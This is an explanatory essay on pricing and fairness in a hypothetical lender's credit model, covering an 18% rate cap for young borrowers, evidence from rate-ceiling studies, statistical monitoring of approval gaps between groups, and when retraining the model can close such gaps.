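At the 18% cap, the break-even default probability is 0.13 / 0.78, or 16.7%. The lender expects to lose money on any loan to a young borrower whose default probability is higher. If the 22-year-old's default probability is 20%, the lender expects to earn $7 after the cost of funds on a $6,000 loan at 21.4%, but to lose $156 on the same loan at 18%.

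The lender can decline the application, accept the $156 as a subsidy, or change the terms. If it subsidises, the cost may grow faster than it would expect from past applications, because other lenders will quote the riskiest young applicants more than 18%, giving those applicants the most reason to accept this lender's offer.

The cut-off of 16.7% can also change while the cap stays the same. If the cost of funds rises from 5% to 7%, the cut-off falls to 14.1%, and some young applicants who qualified last month no longer do. If the cost of funds stays at 5% but the lender loses 80% of the principal on a default instead of 60%, the cut-off is 13.3%. A lender that collects monthly instalments has to calculate the cut-off month by month, because it earns interest on a shrinking balance and is owed less when a borrower stops paying.

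A search for a smaller loan for the 22-year-old might look like this. The default probabilities are invented, and are lower for smaller loans because they are easier to repay.

| Loan | Default probability | Break-even rate | Break-even rate if each loan costs $180 to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 20% | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| $5,000 | 18% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| $4,000 | 16% | 17.4% | 22.7% |
| $3,000 | 14% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

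The software can offer $4,000 at 18% if it ignores handling costs, but no loan in the table works once they are included, because $180 is 3% of a $6,000 loan and 6% of a $3,000 loan. The lower risk of the smaller loan hardly makes up for this. In *Credit for me but not for thee*, a study of a rate cap in Illinois, Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023) explain that most of a lender's administrative costs are fixed. They cite an estimate that a loan at 36% has to be about $2,900 for the lender to break even. A search that tries only smaller amounts may therefore miss a larger loan that would work.

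### Building the cap into the price

A penalty in training makes rates above 18% rarer, while two other designs make them impossible. In one, the last step of the model multiplies the cap by a number between 0 and 1, so the rate offered to a young borrower cannot exceed 18%. If the committee later lowers the cap to 16%, the engineers can replace 18% with 16% in that step in a minute, but the model will still approve the applicants it learned to approve at 18%.

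The other design separates prediction from pricing. The model estimates only the probability of default. An ordinary program then calculates the break-even rate and chooses a rate between that and the cap. If the break-even rate is above the cap, the program makes no offer or starts a search. The approval is therefore always consistent with the rate, which clipping doesn't guarantee, and changing the cap affects both.

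The check in the serving layer is still useful under either design, because a new version of the pricing program could ship with an old cap, or the lender could replace the program with another supplier's product. If the cap is already built into the price, the serving-layer check should never change an offer, so engineers who find even one clipped rate in the log know that something upstream is broken.

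### Fees, birth dates, rounding and birthdays

The credit committee left fees out of the cap. On a one-year loan of $6,000 repaid monthly, the cap costs the lender about $117 in interest, which a fee of the same size would recover. The Illinois law closes this gap with an "all-in" rate that counts charges other than interest. The lender could more simply add a second rule that no borrower under 25 pays a higher fee than an older borrower would on the same loan.

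An application with a missing age goes to staff, but one with a wrong age can pass every check. Some systems fill an empty date field with a placeholder such as 1 January 1900, which makes the applicant well over 100 and exempt from the cap. Checking that ages fall within a plausible range catches this error. Other records give only a year of birth. *Are Young Borrowers Bad Borrowers?* (Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak, 2013) used credit records of this kind, so it relied on data from the fourth quarter, by which time most people have had their birthday. A lender with only a birth year should treat everyone born in 2001 as 24 until the end of 2026. The lender gives up some interest from people who are already 25, but never overcharges anyone who is still 24.

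Rounding can push a rate above the cap after it has passed the check. An 18% annual rate is 0.0493% a day, but a billing system that keeps two decimal places will store 0.05%, which comes to 18.25% a year. The lender should apply the cap to the rate the billing system will use. It also has to decide how to annualise a monthly rate, because 1.5% a month is 18% a year by simple multiplication and 19.6% with compounding.

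The cap creates a jump at age 25. If the lender clips the rate, an applicant with the 22-year-old's risk pays 18% the day before turning 25 and 21.4% the day after. If it declines such applicants instead, the same person is refused a loan the day before and offered one at 21.4% the day after. Because the rule uses the applicant's age on the day of the offer, a processing delay can also move someone out of the capped group, and a lender short of profit could delay offers deliberately. Using the age on the day of the application removes that incentive. To make the jump smaller, the lender could raise the cap by one point a year, from 18% at 24 to 22% at 28, if the law allows age-based pricing. This would also restrict the rates of older borrowers.

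### Who loses credit under a ceiling?

According to the break-even formula, a ceiling shuts out the riskiest borrowers. Chile provides a test of this prediction because a new law gradually lowered the maximum rate on consumer loans from 54% to 36%, starting in December 2013. *The impact of interest rate ceilings on households' credit access* (Madeira, 2019) compares households just above and just below the legal limit, using survey answers matched to bank loan records.

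The comparison needs a rate for every household, including those with no loan. Madeira's 2017 slides on the study describe how it calculated rates for 4,118 households. A statistical model estimated each household's default probability from its income, debts, risk of unemployment, age and other traits. A formula much like the one above converted this probability into a break-even rate. The formula assumes the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, interest included, and adds an administrative cost of 7.5% or 10% of the loan. Households with rates up to 5 points above the ceiling should resemble those up to 5 points below it, except that a lender can legally charge the break-even rate only to the second group.

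In the working-paper version, Madeira reports that being above the ceiling reduced the probability of getting credit by 8.7% on average. According to the slides, 12.7% of loan users were shut out of new bank loans in the third quarter of 2013, before the law took effect, and 22.4% were shut out in the last quarter of 2015. The 9.7-point difference amounts to about 197,000 people. Chile's bank regulator, using a different method, estimated 151,000 to 227,000.

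These figures depend on the administrative cost, which Madeira had to assume. The newly excluded share is 7.2% with a cost of 6% and 11.2% with a cost of 12%. The direction of the result is the same in both cases, but a good part of its size comes from the formula.

Madeira found that the ceiling affected the youngest, least educated and poorest households most. Age itself seems to explain only some of this. In the default model, being 20 years younger raises a default probability of 20% to about 24% when income, debts, education and the other traits stay the same. Young households may have lost credit largely because they earn less. *A micro dataset on delinquency risk, loan motivations and credit access* (Madeira, 2019) provides public survey records on 16,770 households, including ages, late payments and estimated rates, so others can check the pattern.

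Cuesta and Sepúlveda studied the same law in *Price regulation in credit markets*, using administrative records on individual borrowers. Rates on the loans that banks still made fell by 9%, and the number of loans fell by 19%. The 19% drop is about twice Madeira's figure, though Madeira counted excluded borrowers rather than loans.

An 18% cap would be much more restrictive than Chile's. Given its costs, the invented lender could accept borrowers with default probabilities up to 43% under a 54% ceiling, 32% under a 36% ceiling, and 16.7% under its own 18% cap.

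### Are young borrowers worse risks?

In the United States, Title 3 of the CARD Act of 2009 has barred card companies since February 2010 from issuing a credit card to anyone under 21 without a co-signer or proof that they can repay. It also bans card companies from recruiting customers near campuses. The provision restricts access to credit without capping interest rates, so it can show what happens when young people lose credit but not how lenders respond to a rate cap.

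Debbaut and colleagues compared people who turned 20 or 21 in 2010 with people who turned 22 to 24, before and after the CARD Act. The older group went through the same recession without the new restriction. The 20-year-olds became 8 percentage points less likely to have a card, a fall of 15%. Those who had a card were 3 percentage points more likely to have a co-signer, a rise of 35%. The published version, *The CARD Act and Young Borrowers* (Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak, 2016), reports the same effects. These figures are probably underestimates, because the Act also kept some young people out of the credit records.

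Cooper, Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado found in *Consumption, Credit, and the Missing Young* that more young adults were missing from credit records after the Act, and that the numbers had only partly recovered by 2018. According to a summary in the ABA Banking Journal (2019), a bankers' trade publication, people subject to the Act opened their first account 6.4 months later than those old enough to be exempt. The average credit score of 20-year-olds rose by nearly 20 points between 2006 and 2018, which suggests that card companies kept the safest young customers and dropped the rest. The recession makes these changes harder to attribute to the Act, since young people may also have wanted less credit.

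Some young borrowers turned to other debt. *When Consumer Financial Protection Spills Over* links the limits on campus credit card marketing to an 8.4% rise in student loan borrowing, and a 14% rise among less affluent students. If the loans were cheaper than the cards, switching may have saved these borrowers money.

The data on defaults are more awkward for anyone who wants to protect young borrowers. In US records from 2005 to 2008, Debbaut and colleagues found that cardholders aged 35 to 44 were 10 percentage points more likely to be in serious default (at least 90 days late, in collections or bankrupt) than those aged 18 to 20. Part of the gap arises because a bad debt can stay on a record for years and a 19-year-old has had little time to acquire one. When they counted only new serious defaults, the youngest group appeared to default about as often as people in their twenties. The youngest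 group also had slightly more minor late payments.

They also used the Act to study what kind of person gets a card early. Before 2010, people who got their first card at 21 had either chosen to wait or been refused by lenders. After 2010, this group also included people who would have had a card at 19 or 20 if the law had let them. The later group defaulted less, so the Act had delayed credit for some of the safer borrowers, perhaps because card companies had already been screening out the riskier ones.

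Chile's default model and the American card records seem to show conflicting patterns of default by age, but they measure different things. Madeira held income and debts constant across household heads with all kinds of consumer loans, while the typical American aged 18 to 20 had a card limit of $1,000 and could not run up much debt on it. The hypothetical lender makes $6,000 loans, so it should estimate default by age from its own loan records before assuming either pattern.

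### Fewer loans, or fewer borrowers?

In March 2021 Illinois capped the all-in rate at 36% for lenders other than banks and credit unions. Bolen and colleagues compared unsecured instalment loans, the same kind as the 22-year-old's, in the six months on either side of that date with those made in the same months in Missouri, which has no cap. The number of loans to subprime borrowers (credit scores below 600) fell by 38% and the average loan to them grew by 35%, as would be expected from lenders with fixed costs and a capped rate. Total lending to the group fell by 14%.

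Bolen and colleagues also report 16% more loans to prime borrowers, those with the best credit scores. This result is weaker because the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero in their county-level analysis.

A survey by the Online Lenders Alliance, a trade group, went by email to about 38,860 customers of four firms that had left Illinois, and 699 replied. Of these, 39% said their finances had got worse since their lender stopped offering loans, and 11% said their finances had improved.

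In Credit Slips' *Impact of the Illinois Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2023), Adam Levitin criticized a working version of the study. Levitin's best point is that the study counts loans, not borrowers. If someone takes one $2,000 loan instead of two $1,000 loans, the count falls by one but the person borrows the same amount. In the working version, the number of loans fell by 30% and their average size rose by 37%, from which Levitin calculated that total lending had fallen by only 4%. The published figures weaken this point, since a fall of 14% is harder to explain by people merging their loans. Levitin's objection to the survey still holds, because fewer than 2% of the customers replied, the lenders' own association asked the questions, and nothing separates the effect of the cap from the effects of the pandemic or inflation.

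A later study answers the complaint about counting loans by following households. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses credit records from Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which all adopted 36% caps, and from seven states that did not. Among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, debt fell by 16.9% relative to similar borrowers in the other states, and the number of accounts fell by about 20%. *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), a summary by New York Fed economists on Liberty Street Economics, puts the difference in debt at around $2,000 per borrower five quarters after a cap. Somewhat safer borrowers, in the second to fifth tenths, got more credit than before. An 18% cap for one age group could have a similar side effect if the lender gives older customers the credit it no longer offers to risky 22-year-olds.

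Both American studies group people by credit score, not age, so they support the general prediction about risk but provide no evidence about young borrowers in particular. They also concern laws that bind many lenders, whereas the invented lender's cap applies only to its own loans. An applicant it declines can go to a competitor, which makes exclusion less likely than in Illinois, but the cap does not protect that applicant if the competitor charges 30%, as it may.

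### What a cap might protect borrowers from

The simplest argument for a cap is that expensive debt hurts people. Borrowers who still get a loan clearly gain, as the 22-year-old does by saving $117. Levitin adds that people who lose access to very expensive loans also save the cost of those loans, which studies of credit access leave out. If such loans had been causing people to fall behind, late payments should have fallen once the loans were gone. Chakrabarti and colleagues found no such improvement among the riskiest borrowers. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, though their estimate is imprecise. It also doesn't prove that losing credit harmed these borrowers, since they did not fall behind more often.

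A high rate might also cause some of the defaults that lenders use to justify it. *Consumer Debt and Poverty*, by Bertoletti, Borraz and Sanroman, finds that interest rates explain at least 30% of the gap in default risk between vulnerable and other borrowers. Some of that link must exist because lenders charge more when they expect a default. The effect of a lower rate would have to be large for the 22-year-old's loan to break even under the cap. The cap lowers the monthly payment from $560 to $550, and the default probability would have to fall from 20% to 16.7%.

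The case for a cap is stronger when lenders have market power. Suppose the model proposes a rate of 21.4% for a young applicant whose default probability is only 10%. The break-even rate is 12.2%, so the lender could still make the loan profitably at 18%. Economists disagree about how often this happens. In the 2019 abstract of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation in Credit Markets* (2019), Cuesta and Sepúlveda put Chilean consumers' loss from an interest rate ceiling at 3.5% of average income and concluded that the ceiling would do harm even under a monopoly. In the current version, they put the loss at 2.5% and find that the same ceiling would make people better off in a less competitive market. Both conclusions come from a simulated market, and the reversal shows how sensitive they are to the way the simulation is built.

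The lender can check how the cap affects its own loans by logging the break-even rate next to every rate it clips. In the two-week trial, its rule would have changed 140 offers. If 110 of them had break-even rates below 18%, the cap would mostly have reduced the lender's margin, but if only 20 did, it would mostly have led to losses or refusals.

The third argument is that some borrowers, especially young ones, misjudge what a loan will cost. Citing Chile's bank regulator, Madeira lists lower rates for inattentive or poorly informed borrowers among the possible benefits of a ceiling. But Debbaut and colleagues argue that ignorance is probably not the main cause of serious default, because default peaks in middle age while financial literacy is lowest among the young and the old. Bolen and colleagues cite their own earlier review, in which most users of small loans understood the product and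 predicted their repayments accurately.

But default is a poor measure of misjudgement. A borrower who overpays every month and never misses a payment looks like a success in the credit records, and Debbaut and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether card borrowing is sensible without knowing what the borrower wanted. The lender could measure misjudgement better by asking young applicants, before they sign, how many dollars of interest they expect to pay, and comparing their answers with the contract.

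## Measuring the gap between groups on live decisions

The lender's second policy limits the gap between groups' approval rates to 5 percentage points. To apply it, the lender has to choose which gap to measure and over how many decisions, and it may lack some of the data it needs.

### Three measures of the gap

Take the week in which the lender approved 275 of 500 women (55%) and 310 of 500 men (62%). If P(A | B) stands for the share of group B to whom A applies, three common measures are:

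- Demographic parity difference: P(approved | woman) − P(approved | man) = 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07, or 7 points against women.
- Disparate impact ratio: P(approved | woman) / P(approved | man) = 0.55 / 0.62 = 0.89.
- Equal opportunity difference: P(approved | woman who would repay) − P(approved | man who would repay).

The first two need only each applicant's sex and the decision. A monitor can calculate them from four running totals (the applicants and the approvals in each group), so it doesn't have to store anyone's sex after counting them. The third also requires knowing which applicants would repay, including those the lender refused.

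The best-known limit on the ratio comes from hiring. Under its 1978 guidelines, the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agency voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind this rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The four-fifths test and a limit on the difference between selection rates can give opposite results.

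| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio | 5-point limit | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 55% | 7 points | 0.89 | fails | passes |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.83 | fails | passes |
| 6% and 4% | 2 points | 0.67 | passes | fails |

The ratio test allows a smaller difference when approvals are rare. If one group's approval rate is 60%, the other's can be 12 points lower and still pass, but if it is 6%, the other's can be only 1.2 points lower. The lender's 5-point limit is stricter than the ratio test whenever the higher approval rate is above 25%. A sample credit-scoring requirement from arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software designs, limits the difference to 10 points and requires a ratio of at least 0.80. With those numbers, the difference limit is stricter only when the higher approval rate is above 50%.

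The ratio also depends on which outcome the lender counts. If the lender approves 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but it refuses women at five times the rate of men.

### How often chance crosses the limit

Even if the true approval rate is 60% for both women and men, each week's measured rates will differ by chance. With 500 applicants in each group, the standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is

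√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A 5-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, so the measured gap crosses the limit by chance alone in about 11% of weeks. Over a year the lender can expect five or six false alarms, and the probability of at least one is above 99%.

The same noise hides real gaps. If the true rates are 55% and 62%, the measured gap will be 5 points or less in about a quarter of weeks.

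The four-fifths test is much steadier at these approval rates, but not at low ones. With a true approval rate of 6% in both groups and 500 applicants in each, the test would fail by chance in roughly a third of weeks. Under the EEOC guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths might not count as adverse impact if it came from small numbers and was not statistically significant, and a ratio above four-fifths might count if the difference was both statistically and practically significant.

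arc42's requirement calls for an alert only when a breach lasts more than 24 hours. This removes brief glitches but very little of the sampling noise. If the lender recalculates the gap every day over the past seven days, today's figure and yesterday's share six days of data, so a gap that arose by chance will usually still be there tomorrow.

### Longer windows, margins of error and small groups

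The simplest remedy is to count over a longer period. With four weeks of data, or 2,000 applicants per group, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the measured gap exceeds the 5-point limit by chance in only about one window in 800. But the monitor reacts more slowly. If a gap of 7 points opens suddenly, the four-week average will be 1.75 points after one week and 3.5 after two, and will pass 5 only in the third. If the gap comes from lower approvals for women, about 105 women will have lost a loan by then.

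Measurement windows should cover whole weeks. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) tracked how often Google's app store moderated content automatically in December 2025. For Italian and English content, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, so the gap between languages depended on the day. A lender whose staff handle some applications on weekdays could see a similar pattern.

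A second remedy is to report a margin of error. For the week with rates of 55% and 62%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be well within the policy limit or far outside it. The lender could raise an alert only when the whole interval lies above 5 points, but with 500 applicants per group the measured gap would have to exceed 11 points. If the measured gap stayed at 7 points, an alert would require about 4,600 applicants per group, or nine weeks of data. The lender could instead treat the policy as met only when the whole interval lies below 5 points, but then in most weeks it could not confirm that it complies. The credit committee has to choose between these readings, because "differ by no more than 5 percentage points" does not specify whether an inconclusive result counts as compliance.

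Each group needs a minimum sample size before the gap is measured. arc42 suggests a test set with about 100 people of each outcome per group, but that is too few for its own limit of 5 points on the equal opportunity difference. With 100 good payers in each group and a true approval rate of 80% for both, chance alone would push the difference past the limit about one time in three. A high minimum, however, delays the measurement for small groups. If a group sends ten applications a week and the minimum is 500, the lender will have no figure for that group for almost a year.

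The monitoring tool that Baumeister and colleagues built can instead pull a small group's rate towards an expected value. Suppose the lender expects to approve 60% and gives this expectation the weight of 20 imaginary applicants, 12 of them approved. If it then approves two of the first five real applicants, the tool reports (12 + 2) / (20 + 5) = 56% instead of 40%. This makes false alarms rarer, but if the lender is in fact approving only 40% of that group, the reported rate will be slow to approach 40%.

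### Testing after every decision

A standard confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. If the lender runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The lender could keep the total chance below 5% by starting with a 2.5% rate and halving it every week, but by the tenth week the test would require very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

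Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often the lender looks. They imagine a gambler who suspects that the gap exceeds the limit. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on successive pairs of decisions, one for a man and one for a woman, before seeing them. Each pair multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(*m* − *w* − 0.05),

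where *m* and *w* are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.2, the factor is 1.19 if the lender approves only the man, 0.79 if it approves only the woman, and 0.99 if it treats both the same way.

If men's true approval rate is at most 5 points higher than women's, this factor averages 1 or less, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches $40 to at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets on a gap in the other direction. The lender sounds the alarm when either gambler reaches $40, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

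The time to detection depends heavily on how far the gap exceeds the limit. With a true gap of 15 points, a gambler staking 0.2 typically reaches $40 after about 370 pairs, which is less than a week of applications. With a gap of 7 points, reaching $40 takes about 8,900 pairs, or 18 weeks, even with the best possible stake. The real method takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate a good stake from earlier results.

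Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests, both corrected and uncorrected, on credit default, census and health insurance data. The uncorrected tests sometimes found an unfair model sooner, but only in settings where they also flagged a fair model more than half the time. The corrected tests were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also remained valid when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, although it may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

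Comparing many groups is another source of false alarms for a lender. Ten independent comparisons, each with an 11% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one in 68% of weeks. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes research on merging several such tests into a single valid one. Merging is easy with gamblers, because the average of their holdings is subject to the same limit as each gambler's own. But an alarm based on the average does not show which group has the gap.

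### Monitors that report a range

Henzinger and colleagues' monitors report a range for the gap, which is more useful than an alarm to a credit committee that wants to watch the gap grow from 2 points to 4. The range's confidence level can mean two different things. A "pointwise sound" monitor has, say, a 95% probability of being right at any given moment, but Cano and colleagues point out that it will almost surely be wrong at some moment if it runs long enough. A "uniformly sound" monitor has a 95% probability of never being wrong. A lender that acts the first time the range rises above the limit needs a uniformly sound monitor.

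For *t* pairs of decisions and an allowed error of δ, the pointwise monitor puts this margin on either side of the measured gap:

√(2 ln(2/δ) / *t*)

The uniform monitor uses a wider one:

√(4.26 × (2 ln(1.28 ln 4*t*) + ln(2/δ)) / *t*)

With δ at 5%, the lender would get the following margins. The last column gives the time needed to show that the true gap is above 5 points when the measured gap is 7.

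| Method | Margin after one week (500 pairs) | Pairs for a margin of 2 points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval, one look | 6 points | 4,600 | 9 weeks |
| Pointwise monitor | 12 points | 18,400 | 37 weeks |
| Uniform monitor | 26 points | 99,000 | almost 4 years |

The monitors' margins are wide partly because the formulas assume only that each outcome is a yes or a no, so they allow for the most variable decisions possible. Chugg and colleagues' test adapts to the observed decisions, so it could detect the same gap in about 18 weeks. The uniform monitor is too slow to enforce a 5-point limit for a lender of this size, but a bank with 100,000 applications a week could use it.

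These formulas also assume that each group's approval probability stays fixed. If the gap is 3 points for six months and then 7 points for one, a monitor that uses the whole history will report about 3.6 points. Cano and colleagues describe a monitor for changing probabilities, but it needs an exact model of how each decision alters the next probability, and lenders seldom have one.

Henzinger and colleagues also built a monitor for systems with hidden states that affect the outcomes. Suppose the lender's model behaves differently when most applications come from one advertising partner, and the monitor has no data on where they come from. A month of data might then reflect only one state. To avoid reporting a result too early, the monitor needs an upper bound on how long the starting state can noticeably affect the system. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the best available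 bound was about 170,000 steps. Each update took 47 microseconds on average, but reducing the margin to 10 points would have required about a trillion observations, which would take millions of years at the lender's 1,000 applications a week.

Writing such a check is much easier than giving it a guarantee. In the language that Baumeister and colleagues extended, an alarm on the approval gap takes one line, here with a window of four weeks:

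```text
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: woman, over: 28d)
          - approved.prob(given: !woman, over: 28d)) > 0.05
```

The line compares two measured rates without a margin of error, so it will produce the false alarms described above unless the lender chooses a long enough window.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Cano and colleagues note that many formulas for equal opportunity assume repayment outcomes are known whatever the lender decides. In practice, the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

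Suppose 300 of the 500 women and 300 of the 500 men would repay. The lender approves 275 women, including 240 who would repay, and 310 men, including 270 who would repay. It therefore approves 80% of the women who would repay and 90% of the men who would, an equal opportunity difference of 10 points against women. But the lender sees repayment only among the applicants it approved, and that rate is 87% for both women and men, so the groups look equal. Any number of the 225 women and 190 men it refused might have repaid, so its records are consistent with a difference anywhere from 48 points against women to 41 points in their favour.

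The lender can narrow this range by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approves one in 20, each one who repays counts as 20 people in the estimate. Chugg and colleagues use similar weights to audit data that don't represent the whole population, and their bound on the time needed to detect a gap grows with the square of the largest weight. Sampling is also expensive. If a typical refused applicant has a 30% chance of default, a $6,000 loan at 18% loses $624 on average, given the lender's costs. One in 20 of the week's 415 refusals is about 21 loans, so the sample would cost about $13,000 a week.

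Even for approved borrowers, the lender must wait a year to learn the outcome of a one-year loan. The equal opportunity difference it calculates this December describes decisions from last December, perhaps by a model it has since replaced. Under arc42's requirement, an alert is sent when any fairness measure breaches its limit for more than 24 hours, which makes sense for approval rates but not for a measure that is a year out of date. The lender could use an early sign, such as a missed first payment, if it predicts default equally well for both groups.

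Baumeister and colleagues deal with a longer delay in their test on COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Their rule counts a new offence only if it occurs within two years of the assessment, so the monitor has to keep each case open until an offence occurs or two years pass.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

The lender cannot compare women with men if it doesn't collect applicants' sex, and the law sometimes prohibits it from doing so. It could infer sex from first names, but wrong guesses change the measured gap.

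If the errors have nothing to do with the lending decision, they make the gap look smaller. Let *a* be the share of inferred women who are women and *b* the share of inferred men who are men. Then

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1).

With 90% accuracy in both groups, a true gap of 7 points appears as 5.6. With 80% accuracy it appears as 4.2, so the lender seems to comply with its policy.

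Errors in inferring ethnicity can instead exaggerate the gap when they are related to the decision. Suppose a lender infers ethnicity from neighbourhood. It receives 500 applications from Hispanic people, half of whom live in mostly Hispanic areas, and 500 from White people, who all live elsewhere. It approves 48% of applicants from the mostly Hispanic areas and 62% of everyone else. The true approval rates are 55% for Hispanic applicants and 62% for White applicants, a gap of 7 points. But the lender labels only applicants from the mostly Hispanic areas as Hispanic, so it measures a gap of 14 points. This kind of error is plausible in practice, since three of the four language models in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues denied more applications when only the neighbourhood changed.

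A lender can't tell from the inferred labels alone which of these errors it has. It needs a sample of applicants who have stated their group, and it should check the guesses separately for approvals and refusals. The guesses could be 90% accurate overall even if most of the mistakes fall among approved applicants. People who state their group may also differ from those who don't, so even this sample is an imperfect check.

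### Why the lender cannot equalise everything

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires them among people who would default. If the two groups repay at different rates, a lender cannot satisfy equalised odds and also have equal overall approval rates unless its decisions are unrelated to repayment.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let the lender approve a share *t* of those who would repay and a share *f* of those who would default, with the same *t* and *f* for women and men. Then

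gap in approval rates = (*t* − *f*) × gap in repayment rates.

The left side is zero only if the repayment rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the lender is just as willing to lend to people who will default as to people who will repay.

Suppose 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants would repay, and in both groups the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. It then approves 58% of men and 50% of women, an 8-point gap that exceeds the 5-point limit. The lender could bring the gap within the limit by approving more women who would default or refusing more men who would repay, but either change would violate equalised odds.

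## Retraining a model when the gap crosses its limit

When the monitor reports an approval gap above 5 points, retraining the pricing model helps only if the model is the source of the gap. Retraining also takes weeks. A lender that retrains at every alarm will often retrain a model that isn't causing the gap, and may widen the gap.

### The loop

This version opens one case per problem and leaves the diagnosis to people.

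```text
LIMIT = 5     # points: a larger gap opens a case
RESET = 3     # points: a smaller gap closes it
WAIT  = 28    # days of decisions needed to judge a repair

every day:
    gap = approval_gap(last 28 days)

    if state == "normal" and gap > LIMIT:
        state = "repairing"
        start_fallback()
        open_case(gap)

    if state == "repairing" and repair_is_live():
        state = "waiting"
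        stop_fallback()

    if state == "waiting" and days_since_release() >= WAIT:
        if gap < RESET:
            state = "normal"
        else:
            ask_committee(gap)

to repair a case:
    cause = diagnose()
    if retraining_can_fix(cause):
        candidate = train(new_data, fairness_limit)
        if passes_comparison(candidate, current) and committee_approves(candidate):
            release(candidate)
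        else:
            ask_committee()
    else:
        fix(cause)
```

The waiting period matches the monitor's four-week window. A week after a release, three-quarters of the decisions in the window still come from the old model, so even a perfect repair would seem to have failed.

Even over four weeks, chance shifts the measured gap by a point or two, so a true gap near 5 points would cross a single limit repeatedly. The reset level keeps these crossings from opening more than one case. If the gap settles at 4 points after a repair, the credit committee decides whether to close the case.

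The fallback protects applicants during the weeks it takes to repair the model. For example, loan officers could review refusals just below the cut-off. The lender then has to log both the model's decision and the final one, because the officers' approvals can bring the measured gap below 5 points even if the model hasn't changed.

### Which gaps can retraining repair?

| Cause | Example | Can retraining repair it? |
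|---|---|---|
| Data fault | A credit bureau's feed loses the history of people who changed their surname | No. The lender has to repair the feed, or the new model will learn the fault |
| Changed applicants | A new advertising partner sends a different mix of people | Only if the model misjudges the new applicants |
| Biased labels | Staff recorded women's late payments as defaults sooner than men's | Not until the lender corrects the labels |
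| Real difference in risk | A smaller share of women than men would repay | Only with a fairness constraint, usually at a cost in accuracy |
| Another rule downstream | The rate cap turns some approvals into refusals | No. The model may have no gap at all |

If the log records approval rates before and after each rule, the team can use it to identify a downstream cause. Suppose the model approves 60% of both women and men, but 30% of the women and 10% of the men are under 25. If the lender then declines half of the young applicants whom the model approved, because their loans lose money at the capped rate of 18%, the final approval rates are 51% for women and 57% for men, a 6-point gap caused entirely by the cap.

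A change in the applicants can open a gap even if the model stays the same. The earlier example model approves 90% of people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Its approval gap is 1.6 points when 60% of men and 58% of women would repay, but 8 points if the women's figure falls to 50%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses this kind of change, in which demographic parity can fail while equalised odds still holds. If retraining made the model more accurate, so that it approved 95% of people who would repay and 5% of those who would default, the gap would widen to 9 points.

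In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues produced a more extreme case with 2,000 synthetic loan records. They changed the data so that older applicants had lower incomes, then compared three models.

| Model | Approves aged 40 and over | Approves under 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old data | 57.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| Old model, new data | 36.1% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
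| Retrained for accuracy | 25.3% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Chosen for equal approval rates | 45.4% | 43.7% | 71.8% |

Retraining for accuracy made the gap wider. Motta and colleagues attribute the problem to the new link between age and income, but they also changed the labels so that an older applicant needed a higher income to count as a good loan. The retrained model learned that rule. A model retrained on a real lender's data would also learn such a rule, whether the rule reflected a true difference in risk or prejudice in the records.

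### Why biased labels bring the gap back

Suppose 300 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men would repay, but the lender's records wrongly mark 30 of those 300 women as defaulters. A model that matches the records perfectly approves 270 women (54%) and 300 men (60%), a 6-point gap between groups that would repay at the same rate.

If the same staff record the next year's outcomes in the same way, retraining on them produces the same 6-point gap. More data only makes the model learn the error more precisely. The lender's usual tests can't detect the problem because the test records contain the same error. Measured against those records, the model is 100% accurate and its equal opportunity difference is zero. The lender has to use the raw payment dates and apply one definition of default, such as 90 days late, to everyone.

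### Learning only from approved applicants

Retraining also needs examples with known outcomes, and the lender has none for the people it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender that retrained on such data 12 times. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the first training set included no one from that group who had repaid. In each period, the lender trained a model on its records, decided on 100 new applicants and some who had reapplied, and recorded the outcomes of the loans it made. It approved 0.0% of the group, so it never collected the repayment records that could have corrected the model. With a representative first training set, it approved 58.6%.

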